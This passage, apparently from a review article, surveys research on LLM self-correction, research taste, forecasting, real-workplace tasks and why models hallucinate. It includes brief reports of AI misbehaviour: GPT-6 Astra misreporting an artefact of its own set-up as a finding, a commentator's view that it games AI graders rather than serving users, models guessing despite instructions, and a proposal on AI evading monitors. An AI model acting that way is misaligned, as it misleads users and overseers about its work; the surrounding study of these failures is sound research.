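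They raised two further objections that still apply to newer studies:

- Cost: revision uses several responses, so the fair comparison is with another method that uses as many. When copies of GPT-3.5 debated their answers, accuracy on GSM8K reached 83.0% with nine responses. A simple majority vote over nine separate answers reached 88.2%.
- Instructions: one Self-Refine task was to write text that included 20 to 30 given concepts, but the first prompt didn't clearly ask for all of them. Revision raised coverage from 44% to 67%. Huang and colleagues put the full request in the first prompt and got 82% immediately, after which revision lowered coverage to 75%.

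### Finding a mistake and repairing it

In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested finding mistakes and correcting them separately. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions by Google's PaLM 2 to five kinds of puzzle, with the first mistake in each labelled. In one solution, the model had to sort "hypochlorite", "ponderosa", "phone" and "credulity" alphabetically. It compared the letters correctly but left "hypochlorite" out of the combined list.

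People without special expertise labelled four of the five kinds of puzzle and agreed with each other almost perfectly. GPT-4, the best of the five models tested, gave the exact location of the first mistake, or correctly reported that there was none, only 53% of the time.

PaLM 2 was much better at repairing wrong answers when researchers gave it the true location of the mistake. It wrote a different version of that step and continued from there, which repaired between 18% and 44% of the wrong answers, depending on the puzzle. Restarting from a random step repaired only 5% to 22%, so the benefit didn't come only from trying again.

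Even when the model was given the true location of a mistake, revision made some right answers wrong. A solution can contain a mistake and still reach the right answer, and a new attempt may reach a wrong one. On puzzles about tracking shuffled objects, PaLM 2 corrected 44% of the wrong answers but changed 7% of the right ones to wrong. Tyen and colleagues calculate that these rates would raise a model with 50% accuracy to 68.6% but lower one with 99% accuracy to 92.8%. The 7% is only three answers out of 45, so the 92.8% is a rough estimate.

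Two years later, *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reported that models still struggled to find the first wrong step in a student's solution, even when they were shown a correct solution.

A model can also be better at recognising its wrong answers without being better at correcting them. Li (2026, *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*) gave three older models their own wrong solutions to school mathematics problems. GPT-3.5 identified 82% of them as wrong and Claude 3 Haiku only 10%, yet when Li asked the models to check and correct their solutions, the two corrected similar shares, 27% and 29%. Claude 3 Haiku was presumably solving many of the problems afresh. GPT-3.5's 82% may reflect a tendency to call answers wrong more than an ability to spot errors, because Li tested detection only on wrong solutions, and a model that rejected every solution would have scored 100%.

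Li also suggests that stronger models make fewer but deeper mistakes, which are harder to repair. DeepSeek's chat model, the most accurate of the three, repaired only five of its 30 errors (17%). The idea is plausible, but this sample is far too small to show a real difference between the models.

For small models, repair can be the harder step. Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026), in *More Yap Less Meaning*, showed models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters their wrong reasoning and the right answer, and asked each to write itself a hint that didn't give the answer away. The models then tried again with the hint. Only wrong answers got a second attempt, so accuracy couldn't fall, but on average it rose by just 4.4 points. Many of the hints were vague or illogical, and the longer ones tended to be worse.

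### The same error in two places

A model that can correct a mistake may still fail to do so because of where the mistake appears. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) placed identical errors either in the user's message or in the model's own reply, which the model then continued. The simplest error was the statement that 1 + 1 is 3. The model corrected the user's statement and suggested a calculator or counting blocks, but when the same statement was in its own reply, it ended the reply there without correcting it.

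Tsui defines the self-correction blind spot as

1 − (success rate with the error in the model's reply ÷ success rate with the error in the user's message).

For example, a model that reaches the right answer 80% of the time when the error is the user's and 28% when it is the model's own has a blind spot of 65%. The average blind spot was 64.5% for 14 open models without reasoning training, and Claude Sonnet 4's was 41.4%. The blind spot resembles self-attribution bias, except that the model isn't asked to rate anything.

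Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89% on average. DeepSeek-V3's success rate at correcting errors in its own reply rose from 57% to 90%, and Qwen3-14B's rose from 12% to 87%. The models were evidently able to correct these errors but often didn't without the added word.

Tsui attributes this to training data. People who write example answers usually supply a clean final version, so the typical example in five common collections of training conversations contains no word such as "wait" or "however" that might introduce a correction. In two collections of answers by reasoning models, the typical example contains 30 such words in one and 170 in the other. Further training on 5,306 such examples reduced Llama-3.1-8B's blind spot by 76%. Hardly any of the examples were about mathematics, though most of the test errors were, so the model had learned a general habit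 of correction.

Tsui acknowledges that the 64.5% doesn't estimate how often models overlook their own mistakes in ordinary use, because the experiment inserted the errors. When models were shown mistakes they had really made and left uncorrected, but presented as the user's, they caught only 4% to 11%. They missed most of these mistakes whether they appeared as the model's own or as the user's, so the blind spot explains only a small part of ordinary failure.

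The main tests also include only wrong answers, so they measure something like w, the rate at which a model corrects wrong answers, but not b, the rate at which it changes right answers to wrong ones. A prompt such as "Wait" might score very well on these tests and still lead a model to abandon right answers.

### Correction within a single answer

Developers have since trained models to correct themselves. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes SCoRe, a method that trains a model on its own first and second attempts. On competition mathematics problems, the trained model's second attempts were 4.4 percentage points more accurate than its first. SCoRe mainly taught the model to leave correct answers alone. The share of correct answers that it changed to incorrect ones fell from 15.8% to 1.4% after training, while the share of incorrect answers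 that it fixed rose from 9.5% to 14.5%.

The model had to train on its own attempts to get better at correcting itself. Training on pairs of wrong and corrected answers worked nearly as well for repairing a fixed set of faulty programs, but it made the model worse at revising programs it had written itself.

Reasoning models attempt and revise within one response. Before giving a final answer, they write a long draft in which they try an approach, test it, write something like "wait" and go back. Reinforcement learning can produce this habit without any examples of it. If the score depends only on the final answer, a draft that goes wrong gets full credit if it recovers and none otherwise, so training makes recovery more common. An answer key provides the feedback during training, but the finished model corrects itself without one.

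Silver and colleagues tested self-correction by inserting errors into models' reasoning. Each model wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution, another model added an error, and the first model continued as if it had written the whole text. In one problem, Eliza earns 1.2 times her usual rate for overtime, and the inserted error changed this to 1.5. Llama 3.3 70B calculated the wrong overtime rate, then noted that the figure in the problem was 1.2 and recalculated.

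The researchers also inserted errors into solutions that a different model had begun. These are the success rates on GSM8K for four of the seven models:

| Model | No inserted error | Error in the model's own reasoning | Error in another model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88% | 11% | 9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96% | 43% | 46% |
| QwQ 32B (reasoning) | 95% | 66% | 24% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 96% | 89% | 87% |

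Llama 3.3 70B had no special reasoning training and still recovered in over 40% of cases, which suggests that reinforcement learning strengthens an ability that large models already have. QwQ's recovery depended on the style of the preceding text and mostly disappeared when the text began with another model's writing. DeepSeek-R1 recovered almost every time, whether or not another model had written the beginning.

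Inserted errors may be easier to notice than natural ones. A misplaced decimal point or a changed number contradicts the problem, whereas a model's own mistake often follows from a misreading that still looks right the second time. But Tsui also found almost no blind spot in reasoning models. DeepSeek-V3 with "Wait" added did about as well as the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, so reasoning training seems to make a model check its own work as it does when "Wait" is added.

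### Which tasks benefit

Newer studies suggest that revision works best when the model can test its answer against definite conditions. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) compared first and revised answers from five models on several kinds of task. The clearest gains came on Boolean satisfiability (SAT) problems. A small example is choosing true or false for A, B and C so that "A or B" and "not A or C" both hold. Checking a SAT solution, like checking a completed sudoku, is much easier than finding one.

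On these problems, revision eliminated about two-thirds of the errors on average. The results for Claude Haiku 4.5 show how much w and b vary between tasks for the same model:

| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Wrong answers repaired (w) | Right answers spoiled (b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | 75.6% | 93.6% | 73% | 0% |
| Hard reasoning puzzles, open answers | 28.8% | 31.9% | 14% | 24% |
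| Hard reasoning puzzles, multiple choice | 35.0% | 34.5% | 20% | 38% |
| Expert-level questions, multiple choice | 11.0% | 13.5% | 12% | 77% |

In the last row, the model changed about three-quarters of its right answers, but its accuracy still rose because it had so few right answers to begin with. It was probably replacing one guess with another. A rise in accuracy after revision is therefore weak evidence that a model detected its mistakes, especially when its initial accuracy was low.

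Some tasks have no single right answer that a model could lose by revising. In Codenames, a player gives a one-word clue that should lead a partner to certain words and away from others. When Stav and colleagues had models revise their clues, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns, and its score dropped by a tenth. The other four models improved. The study didn't compare revision with a vote over several fresh answers, so these gains don't answer the objection about compute that Huang and colleagues raised.

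A second look can make answers worse even when they are easy to check. In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers to make 24, and checking a solution takes only a little arithmetic. Wan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Output Critique*, applied one round of Self-Refine to DeepSeek-R1, and its success rate in this game fell from 85% to 52%. Across five sets of puzzles and mathematics problems, the same procedure lowered DeepSeek-R1's average from 69% to 61% and that of o3-mini, another reasoning model, from 73% to 70%.

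The poor results may be partly due to the prompts. Under one alternative method, which asks the model to go through a checklist, o3-mini's score in the Game of 24 fell from 87% to zero. A model that good at arithmetic is unlikely to have replaced every right answer with a wrong one, and it may have stopped giving its answers in the form the scoring required. Wan and colleagues got better results by having the model restate the problem's quantities and rules before trying again, instead of criticising its answer. This raised the average score across the four larger models they tested, including DeepSeek-R1, from 69% to 72%.

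The largest reported gains need the most caution. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 correction methods on about 100 questions from each of seven sets. Averaged over several models, Self-Refine raised accuracy on doctoral-level science questions from 18.6% to 40.7%. But those questions have four options, so guessing would score 25%, and something other than difficulty must have lowered the first-answer score. On GSM8K, Self-Refine raised accuracy from 86.5% to 91.7%, while asking for step-by-step reasoning in the first answer gave 92.0%.

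Tie and colleagues also directly compare revision with and without outside help. Reflexion, a method in which the model writes down what went wrong and tries again, lowered average accuracy on five of six question sets when the model had no tools. With tools such as web search, it raised accuracy on all six.

### Where the early result still holds

The negative result of 2023 still holds best for models without reasoning training, on questions where they are mostly right and can't quickly check their answers. On BoolQ, for example, a model that has misread a passage has little to check its answer against except the same passage. Revision lowered accuracy on BoolQ for 20 of the 28 models Zhang tested, compared with 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause.

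On BoolQ, Zhang tried five wordings of the request on 11 models, and all of them lowered average accuracy. A neutral prompt lowered it the least. Prompts that pushed harder for a change corrected some additional wrong answers but made even more right answers wrong.

Reasoning models correct many errors before they answer, so the claim that language models can't correct their own reasoning no longer applies to them. But an extra round of general criticism afterwards can still make their answers worse, as it did for DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. Those two models date from early 2025, and none of these studies tested GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. Gemini 3 Pro, the strongest model that Stav and colleagues tested, improved slightly on every task. None of the studies tested how well people revise their own answers under the same conditions, so there is no human baseline for w or b.

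A developer can also avoid some of the harm by having the model revise only selected answers. Zhang trained a small program to predict whether revision would help, using the first answer and signs such as the model's confidence in it. On BoolQ, Qwen2.5-7B scored 80.8% with its first answers, 72.3% when it revised all of them, and 86.0% when the program chose which to revise. On Corr2Cause, revising every answer would have raised Qwen3-Coder-30B's accuracy from 56% to 84%, but it stayed at 56% when the program chose. Zhang treats these results as exploratory because the surviving records don't show for every model that the program was tested on questions it hadn't been trained on.

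## Judgement where there is no answer key

Researchers can measure self-correction because they know which answers were right, but a research group choosing one of several proposals to fund has no answer key.

There are still ways to score the choice, but they measure different things. Other experts can say which proposal they prefer. The group can carry out the project and see whether it works. The person who asked for the recommendation can also say whether it was what they wanted, since even a very good three-year project doesn't help someone who needed a result by spring. These standards can conflict, because experts sometimes agree on a project that then fails, and a project can succeed even though nobody asked for it.

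Much of the research concerns research taste, which is skill at telling which research ideas are worth pursuing before anyone has tried them.

### Ninety-two pairs of proposals

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had models choose between proposals for AI safety research, and used the opinions of experienced researchers as the answer key.

Baig and colleagues started with 93 proposals that full-time researchers had written for a fellowship at Anthropic, each describing a project that one or two people could finish in four months. Claude Opus 4.6 read the proposals and worked out questions that might have prompted them. In one, a user complains that a defence scores well in tests but fails against new attacks in real use, and asks what research would help. Baig and colleagues discarded weak questions and added some of their own, ending up with 45. Opus 4.6 wrote about 80 rough proposals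 for each question, and several rounds of selection, largely by the model, reduced these to three per question. One of the resulting 135 proposals was to measure whether an AI system trying to get past its monitors gains anything from side effects it can observe, such as delays.

Ten AI safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, scored the proposals from 1 to 5. A score of 1 meant typical language model output, and 5 meant something a full-time safety researcher might propose. Four researchers scored the proposals for each question and rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. On average, they had six minutes to assess each proposal and four to discuss it.

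Baig and colleagues measured how often a researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of the two researchers in the other pair. Guessing would give 50%.

| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

The experts barely agreed, and discussion didn't increase their agreement overall. But it seems to have made strong confidence a better sign that others would agree. When researchers were still sure of a preference after hearing a colleague's objections, people outside the conversation were more likely to share it.

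Recordings of the discussions show why the researchers disagreed. In 23% of cases, they had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would work in new situations. In 21%, they weighed importance, novelty and practicality differently. In another 17%, one of them had misread the proposal.

Baig and colleagues then kept only the clearest preferences, which were pairs of proposals where one researcher had strong confidence in both scores after discussion and the scores differed by at least two points. They also limited each proposal to at most ten pairs, because one would otherwise have appeared in 40 of 166. This left 92 pairs from 50 proposals. The two proposals answered the same question in 18 pairs and different questions in 74.

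To estimate how well people would do on the test, Baig and colleagues used the scores from the other discussion pair. For each proposal, they picked the score of one of those two researchers at random. The proposal with the higher score was the preferred one in 77% of cases. For the 50 proposal pairs in which a single outside researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

Nineteen models took the test at their highest reasoning effort. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60% of pairs. None of the other 18 did significantly better than guessing, and the lowest agreed on about 41%. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best models of the time at other kinds of work, scored near chance.

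Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Its overall score was 60%, so it chose the researchers' favourite in only about 23% of the other 18 pairs. Guessing would have scored about 50%, so the model is applying some standard that the researchers don't share.

That standard seems to have been how closely a proposal answered the question. Researchers and models had the same instructions not to focus on this. Yet Baig and colleagues found that the question drove 42% of the models' explanations for pairs of proposals that shared a question, compared with 5% for other pairs. Hiding the question raised the models' accuracy on the 18 shared-question pairs by 17 percentage points. Swapping the order of the proposals could also change a model's stated probability by as much as 25 points.

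Examples of the researchers' earlier preferences helped some models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, but not others, such as Opus 5. Models that saw examples often looked for techniques a particular researcher liked, a shortcut that is little help in judging whether a new proposal is good.

Newer models haven't improved on the result. Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026 and reported the scores in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* (2026). Two newer models scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. Astra came first on Kelly and colleagues' exam of easy questions, so careless reading probably doesn't explain its low score here.

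### Few pairs and short discussions

With only 92 pairs, luck has a large effect. A model that guessed every time would score between 40% and 60% in about 95 of 100 tests, so Fable 5's score is at the edge of that range. If 19 models all guessed independently, the chance that at least one would do that well is almost 40%. The real margin of error is wider because the same proposals appear in several pairs.

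Some evidence suggests that Fable 5 wasn't just lucky. Its score rose with reasoning effort, from 48% at the lowest setting to 60% at the highest. It rose by the same amount, from 46% to 58%, when the model scored each proposal separately. Still, both results come from the same 92 pairs, and the test can't rank the other models. The 17-point gap between Fable 5 and the human estimate is better supported. The true gap is probably between 4 and 30 points, according to a rough calculation that treats the pairs as independent.

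The comparison with people isn't quite even, though. The researchers whose scores gave the 77% had each discussed the proposals with a colleague, while each model judged alone. Before discussion, the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time, although that figure covers all their comparisons and not just the clear ones in the test. The safest conclusion is that, on pairs that at least one researcher found clear, models did worse than researchers who had discussed the proposals. The experiment doesn't show whether a model would beat a researcher working alone, or whether several models would do better after discussing the proposals with each other.

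The researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and the models wrote at most a few thousand tokens per judgement. A funder deciding whether to fund four months of someone's time would normally read the earlier work and ask questions.

The way the proposals were made may also have lowered the models' agreement with the researchers. Opus 4.6 had already rejected most of the candidates it rated as weak, so the remaining differences were probably ones that language models are bad at detecting. Models might have agreed with people more often if the test had included the rejected proposals. This is speculation, since nobody asked the researchers to score them.

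### Citations and experimental results

A more basic objection to TASTE is that its labels record what researchers preferred, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which ones worked. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers each spend more than 100 hours carrying out ideas about language processing, some written by experts and some by a language model. Other experts then reviewed the results, and scores fell much further for the model's ideas than for the human ones. The experts who had rated the ideas on paper had missed something important about how they would turn out.

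Counting citations is a way to score ideas without asking anyone's opinion. TastyBench, a small test from 2025, took 38 papers from early 2024 on training language models by reinforcement learning and ranked them by the citations they gained per month over 15 months. A model summarised the idea in each paper without its results. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 then compared the ideas two at a time, and the comparisons produced a second ranking.

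The two rankings had little in common with any of the three prompts the researchers tried. Longer summaries hardly helped. When the researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the full introductions and methods, which often discuss results, the correlation rose to about 0.5. The failure is a little surprising, because the papers were old enough to have been in the models' training data.

But citations are a poor measure of good taste. A paper can be cited often because its authors are famous or because it came out just when many researchers needed something to cite. TastyBench also has no human baseline. Researchers might do just as badly at guessing which of two papers will be cited faster, in which case the models' low scores would mainly reflect how hard citations are to predict.

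*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could predict experimental results. The researchers collected pairs of competing ideas from conference papers, such as two methods of getting round a model's safety training, and asked which idea in each pair had performed better on a set of benchmarks. Leading models such as OpenAI's o3 did no better than guessing. The researchers then trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs with known results and gave it a tool for finding related papers. This system was right on 77% of 1,585 pairs published after GPT-4.1's original training data ended.

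When experts predicted which of two ideas about language processing would perform better, they were right 48.9% of the time, no better than chance. The trained system was right 64.4% of the time. Experts did agree on the final pairs of research proposals in TASTE, but those were different people judging a different field, so the two results don't contradict each other. Experts can evidently agree about proposals without being able to predict which idea will perform better. A model that disagrees with them therefore isn't necessarily wrong about the research.

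The trained system scored lower on unpublished ideas, at 63.6%. Published ideas are an unusual sample, because researchers seldom write up the ones that failed. Choosing between two methods that both worked well enough to publish is also a narrower skill than recognising a question worth asking. BrainBench, on which models beat neuroscientists at identifying real findings, has the same limit, because researchers had already chosen the experiments.

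Tests of research taste can give opposite results for the same model. GPT-6.2 Astra scored below chance on TASTE but leads TasteVal, a test of "experimental research taste", according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. He adds that TasteVal may mostly measure skill at designing experiments, that another commentator has found serious problems with it, and that some of its answers may have leaked to the model. Even so, designing a good experiment may well be a different skill from picking the proposal that researchers like best.

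### Forecasting contests

Forecasting is the strongest evidence that AI can judge well when nobody yet has the answer. A typical question might be whether a central bank will cut interest rates by the end of August. A forecaster has to decide how much weight to give a speech or a set of figures, then choose a probability with nothing in the question to check it against.

In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, as AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). The contest, on the forecasting website Metaculus, is open to people and machines, and no AI had won it before.

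A bold forecaster sometimes wins a single contest by luck, by being right about a few unlikely events. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Ben Wilson, 2026) compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on questions from May to August 2026. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which is a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small in the spring, but a year before that it was 20 points.

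This human baseline is much stronger than most in research on models' confidence. The professionals forecast regularly, and nobody could look up the outcomes when the forecasts were due. The tie is hard to reconcile with the view that AI systems can recognise patterns but can't weigh uncertain evidence. However, it doesn't prove that the teams are equally good, and a team of ten bots is not the same as one chatbot answering a question.

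Forecasting is easier to learn and to measure than research taste. Each forecasting question comes with a deadline and written rules for deciding the answer, so everyone is scored by the same standard. Developers can test a bot on hundreds of past questions, provided the model hasn't already seen the answers, and keep the changes that help. By contrast, the ten researchers in TASTE spent about 90 hours in total on scoring and discussion to produce 92 usable pairs, nearly an hour per pair.

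Forecasters learn the outcome of every question, including those about events they thought unlikely, but a research group learns the outcomes of only the projects it chose. If it turns down a good idea, it may never find out, and its records won't show the mistake. A project's result also depends on who carries it out. A good idea can fail because of a bug and then be counted as a bad one.

Models can judge poorly even when there are clear rules for deciding the answer. In the study by Khaitan and colleagues, the model was badly overconfident when it forecast whether open conjectures would be settled by a deadline. It had few precedents to learn from, because models have only recently been able to settle research conjectures. Wen and colleagues' model went from guessing to 77% accuracy after training on thousands of scored examples, so a lack of such examples may explain a good part of models'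 poor research taste.

Even in games, where feedback is plentiful, language models don't always choose as well as experts. In *Slay the Spire*, a player builds a deck of cards over a long series of fights, and an early choice can ruin the game much later. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report tests by the research organisation Epoch AI in which GPT-6 Astra won 98% of its games at the basic difficulty. Six months earlier, leading models had struggled to win at all. But at the hardest setting, the best model won 20% of its games, while top human players win an estimated 85%. The models also had to click the right things on the screen, so bad strategy may not explain all their losses.

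### Eleven tasks from a real workplace

At work, the person who assigned a task usually decides whether it was done well, and their instructions rarely include everything they care about. Someone who asks for a newsletter chart doesn't normally add that readers should be able to understand it.

Epoch AI tested this on its own work in October 2026, as Mantell and Stewart describe. It gave six models 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects. Each model got a workspace, a Google account and about as much background information as a new employee. It had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

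In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Epoch graded the models' work with rubrics, lists of requirements that it would also apply to an employee's work. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the highest average score, at 65%.

Hong and colleagues would have rejected every one of these pieces of work or sent it back for revision, despite the score of 65%. The score counts each requirement separately, so work can meet most of them and still be unacceptable. With ten requirements and an independent 65% chance of meeting each, a model would meet all ten only about 1.3% of the time. The requirements that models miss may also be the hard ones. For example, Hong and colleagues found that models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that somebody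 could run.

In a particularly clear example of weak judgement, GPT-6 Astra ran a small trial experiment on other models and set the limit on how much they could write too low, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. Its calculation may have been correct, but it did not suspect that a surprising result might come from its own set-up. Most researchers learn to suspect this after one or two embarrassing results of their own.

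Fable 5.1 failed in another way when it had to design a graphic. It had many examples of Epoch's style, but its chart had so much information that the main point was hard to see. A human designer given the same task made a simple chart. The model had to infer a preference from examples that covered different subjects and were alike mainly in what they left out.

In general, the best models did well on clearly defined work such as programming and data analysis, and worse on tasks where they had to decide what would be informative or how to interpret a result. The open-weight models struggled even with the clearly defined tasks.

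Models are improving at this work, however. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 now usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch has partly automated that step. The test is also harsh in allowing only one attempt without feedback, since a new employee could ask what the chart was for and would expect comments on a first draft.

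Epoch ran the test again in November with six newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of them met the standard for employees, even though Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra lead Epoch's multi-benchmark index of general ability.

Results from freelance work look similar but show faster progress. The Remote Labor Index consists of real freelance projects in areas such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human judges decide whether a client would accept an agent's work by comparing it with what a paid professional delivered. When the index came out, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Claude Fable 5 has since reached 15.8%, roughly double the 8.3% of Claude Opus 4.8.

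These rates don't measure judgement alone. An agent that can't operate a 3D modelling program will fail an architecture project even if it understands what the client wants. Epoch's examples are more useful for assessing judgement, because the models could make charts and run experiments but chose poorly what to put in them and what to conclude. The maintainers who reject code changes that pass every test often object to the same kind of failure.

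### High intelligence, low wisdom

Some users think the gap between the two kinds of ability is growing. Mowshowitz, a commentator who reviews new models, writes that GPT-6.2 Astra has "very high intelligence" and "very low wisdom". In his view, it solves extremely hard problems but has extreme difficulty working out what the user wanted. He had thought developers had overcome this weakness.

He also offers a partial explanation. The model seems very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, which may not be what the user intended, and it often does more than the task called for. If he is right, the model has learned to judge what graders reward instead of what users want. Training could easily have this effect, since a model that practises on millions of automatically graded tasks gets far more feedback from graders than from people who know what they need. This explanation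 would also fit Epoch's finding that models did best on the kind of work that is easiest to grade.

This is one person's opinion, based on his own use and on comments he collected, most of which he describes as negative. People annoyed with a new model are probably more likely to comment than people with no complaints. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded something similar when he announced the model, saying the company still had work to do to make its models pleasant to work with.

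The same review includes evidence against its verdict. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 37.6% on the alignment part of GDPx, a test of practical tasks. The previous best was 9.3%, by Fable 5.2. Much of the gain came from healthcare and insurance tasks, in which GPT-6.2 Astra asked for permission before acting and didn't reveal personal data. Asking first is sensible when you aren't sure what someone wants. Mowshowitz doesn't much trust the measure, and he may be right, because a model that is good at pleasing graders could learn to ask for permission wherever a grader is likely to look for it.

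## Why producing and judging come apart

Mowshowitz suspects that GPT-6.2 Astra has learned to please graders instead of users. Researchers give a similar explanation for a simpler, older failure, in which a model makes up an answer when it could have said "I don't know".

### Tests that give nothing for "I don't know"

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three tries, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three dates were wrong, and the differences between them suggest that the model had no particular date to recall and guessed despite the instruction.

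Most exams encourage guessing. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, a student with no idea should still guess, because even a 5% chance of being right is worth 0.05 points on average. Kalai and colleagues checked ten widely used tests of language models and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". On such tests, a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that abstains when unsure.

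A penalty for wrong answers changes this. Suppose a wrong answer costs k points and "I don't know" still scores zero. An answer with probability p of being right then has an expected score of

p − (1 − p)k,

which is above zero only if p is greater than k/(1 + k). A tester who wants answers only above a confidence of t should therefore set the penalty at t/(1 − t).

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answering pays above | Expected score at 60% confidence | Expected score at 80% confidence |
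|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 | −1.0 |

Kalai and colleagues want the instructions for the main tests to include such a threshold, which would specify when a model's guess is worth making.

Kalai and colleagues attribute the guesses to how a base model is trained. It learns to imitate text, and text about a person's birthday normally gives a date, so the model will produce a date even for someone it has never read about. The share of birthdays that appear only once in the training text is a good estimate of how often this will happen. If that share is 20%, they expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the training text contains no errors. The model could avoid these mistakes by always saying "I don't know", but then it would imitate its training text poorly. They consider such errors inevitable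 only in base models, because later training could teach a model to decline to answer.

This argument proves that guessing raises test scores, but not how much of models' guessing is caused by grading. Developers all face the same public tests, yet on Kelly and colleagues' exam of easy questions, Anthropic's models hedged on far more of the prompts they failed than OpenAI's did, so developers evidently have some control over how their models handle uncertainty. Grading alone also can't explain inflated confidence figures, because a model could guess, give a confidence of only 20%, and get the same score.

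Models didn't abstain more often as the experiment raised the penalty for wrong answers. This doesn't rule out the explanation, because a model that learned to guess during training may keep guessing after the rules change instead of working out the best strategy for each test. Changing the scoring during training is therefore a better test.

### Rewards for being right

Much of the training after next-word prediction also uses right-or-wrong scores. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) argue that this kind of reward makes models overconfident, whereas next-word prediction moves them towards calibration.

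Suppose that the answer to a certain kind of question is A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, and the model can't tell which questions have which answer. In next-word training, the penalty is −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the word that really came next. The average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the true frequencies. If the model gives A 70% and B 30%, its average penalty is 0.61 (using natural logarithms). If it gives A 99% and B 1%, the average rises to 1.39, because the penalty is large whenever the answer is B.

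Reinforcement learning gives a model one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one. Suppose answer A is right 70% of the time and answer B is right the other 30%. A model that answers A with probability p, and B otherwise, earns an average of 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) points. This is 0.58 at p = 0.7 and 0.70 at p = 1, so training pushes the model to answer A every time. The model gets more answers right, but its probability for A is now close to 100% and no longer shows that A is wrong 30% of the time.

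*The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) reports this pattern during training with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method. The base model's confidence in its wrong answers varied a lot. After training, the model put most of its probability on whatever it wrote, whether right or wrong.

Xie and colleagues tested their argument on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, using seven sets of questions. They measured confidence as the probability the model gave to its chosen label. For open questions, they used the probability it gave to "Yes" when asked whether its answer was correct. Further training to imitate correct answers raised the average AUROC from 0.806 to 0.879 and cut the expected calibration error from 0.163 to 0.034.

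The improvement made the model's confidence much more useful. In one experiment, the model looked up background text whenever its confidence in a trivia answer was below a threshold. Before the extra training, raising the threshold from 10% to 90% increased the share of questions that triggered a lookup from 25% to only 31%, because nearly all the model's confidence values were close to zero or one. After the training, the same change increased the share from 2% to 84%.

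The results are good evidence that imitation training can repair calibration, but weak evidence that reinforcement learning damaged it. Xie and colleagues write that GRPO made the model's confidence less reliable, yet they report an AUROC of 0.809 and an ECE of 0.135 after GRPO, both slightly better than at the start. Qwen3-4B had already gone through reinforcement learning, so any damage may have come earlier. The researchers also tested the repaired model on the same kinds of questions it had trained on, so it is unclear whether the repair would carry over to other kinds.

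Rewarding models for correct answers does not always seem to make them overconfident. On Michael and colleagues' life-expectancy test, the models trained to reason at length, which have had the most training of this kind, were much better calibrated than the others. Developers rarely publish the details of their training, though, so they may have added other training that protects calibration. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* also makes a more cautious claim than Xie and colleagues do. Its theory predicts calibration after next-word training but makes no prediction about models after reinforcement learning.

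### Scoring the confidence too

A cleaner test starts from a base model and changes only the reward. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained one copy of the base model Qwen2.5-7B with the usual right-or-wrong reward. Another copy also had to state its confidence q, and its reward was

correct − (q − correct)²,

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second term is the Brier score.

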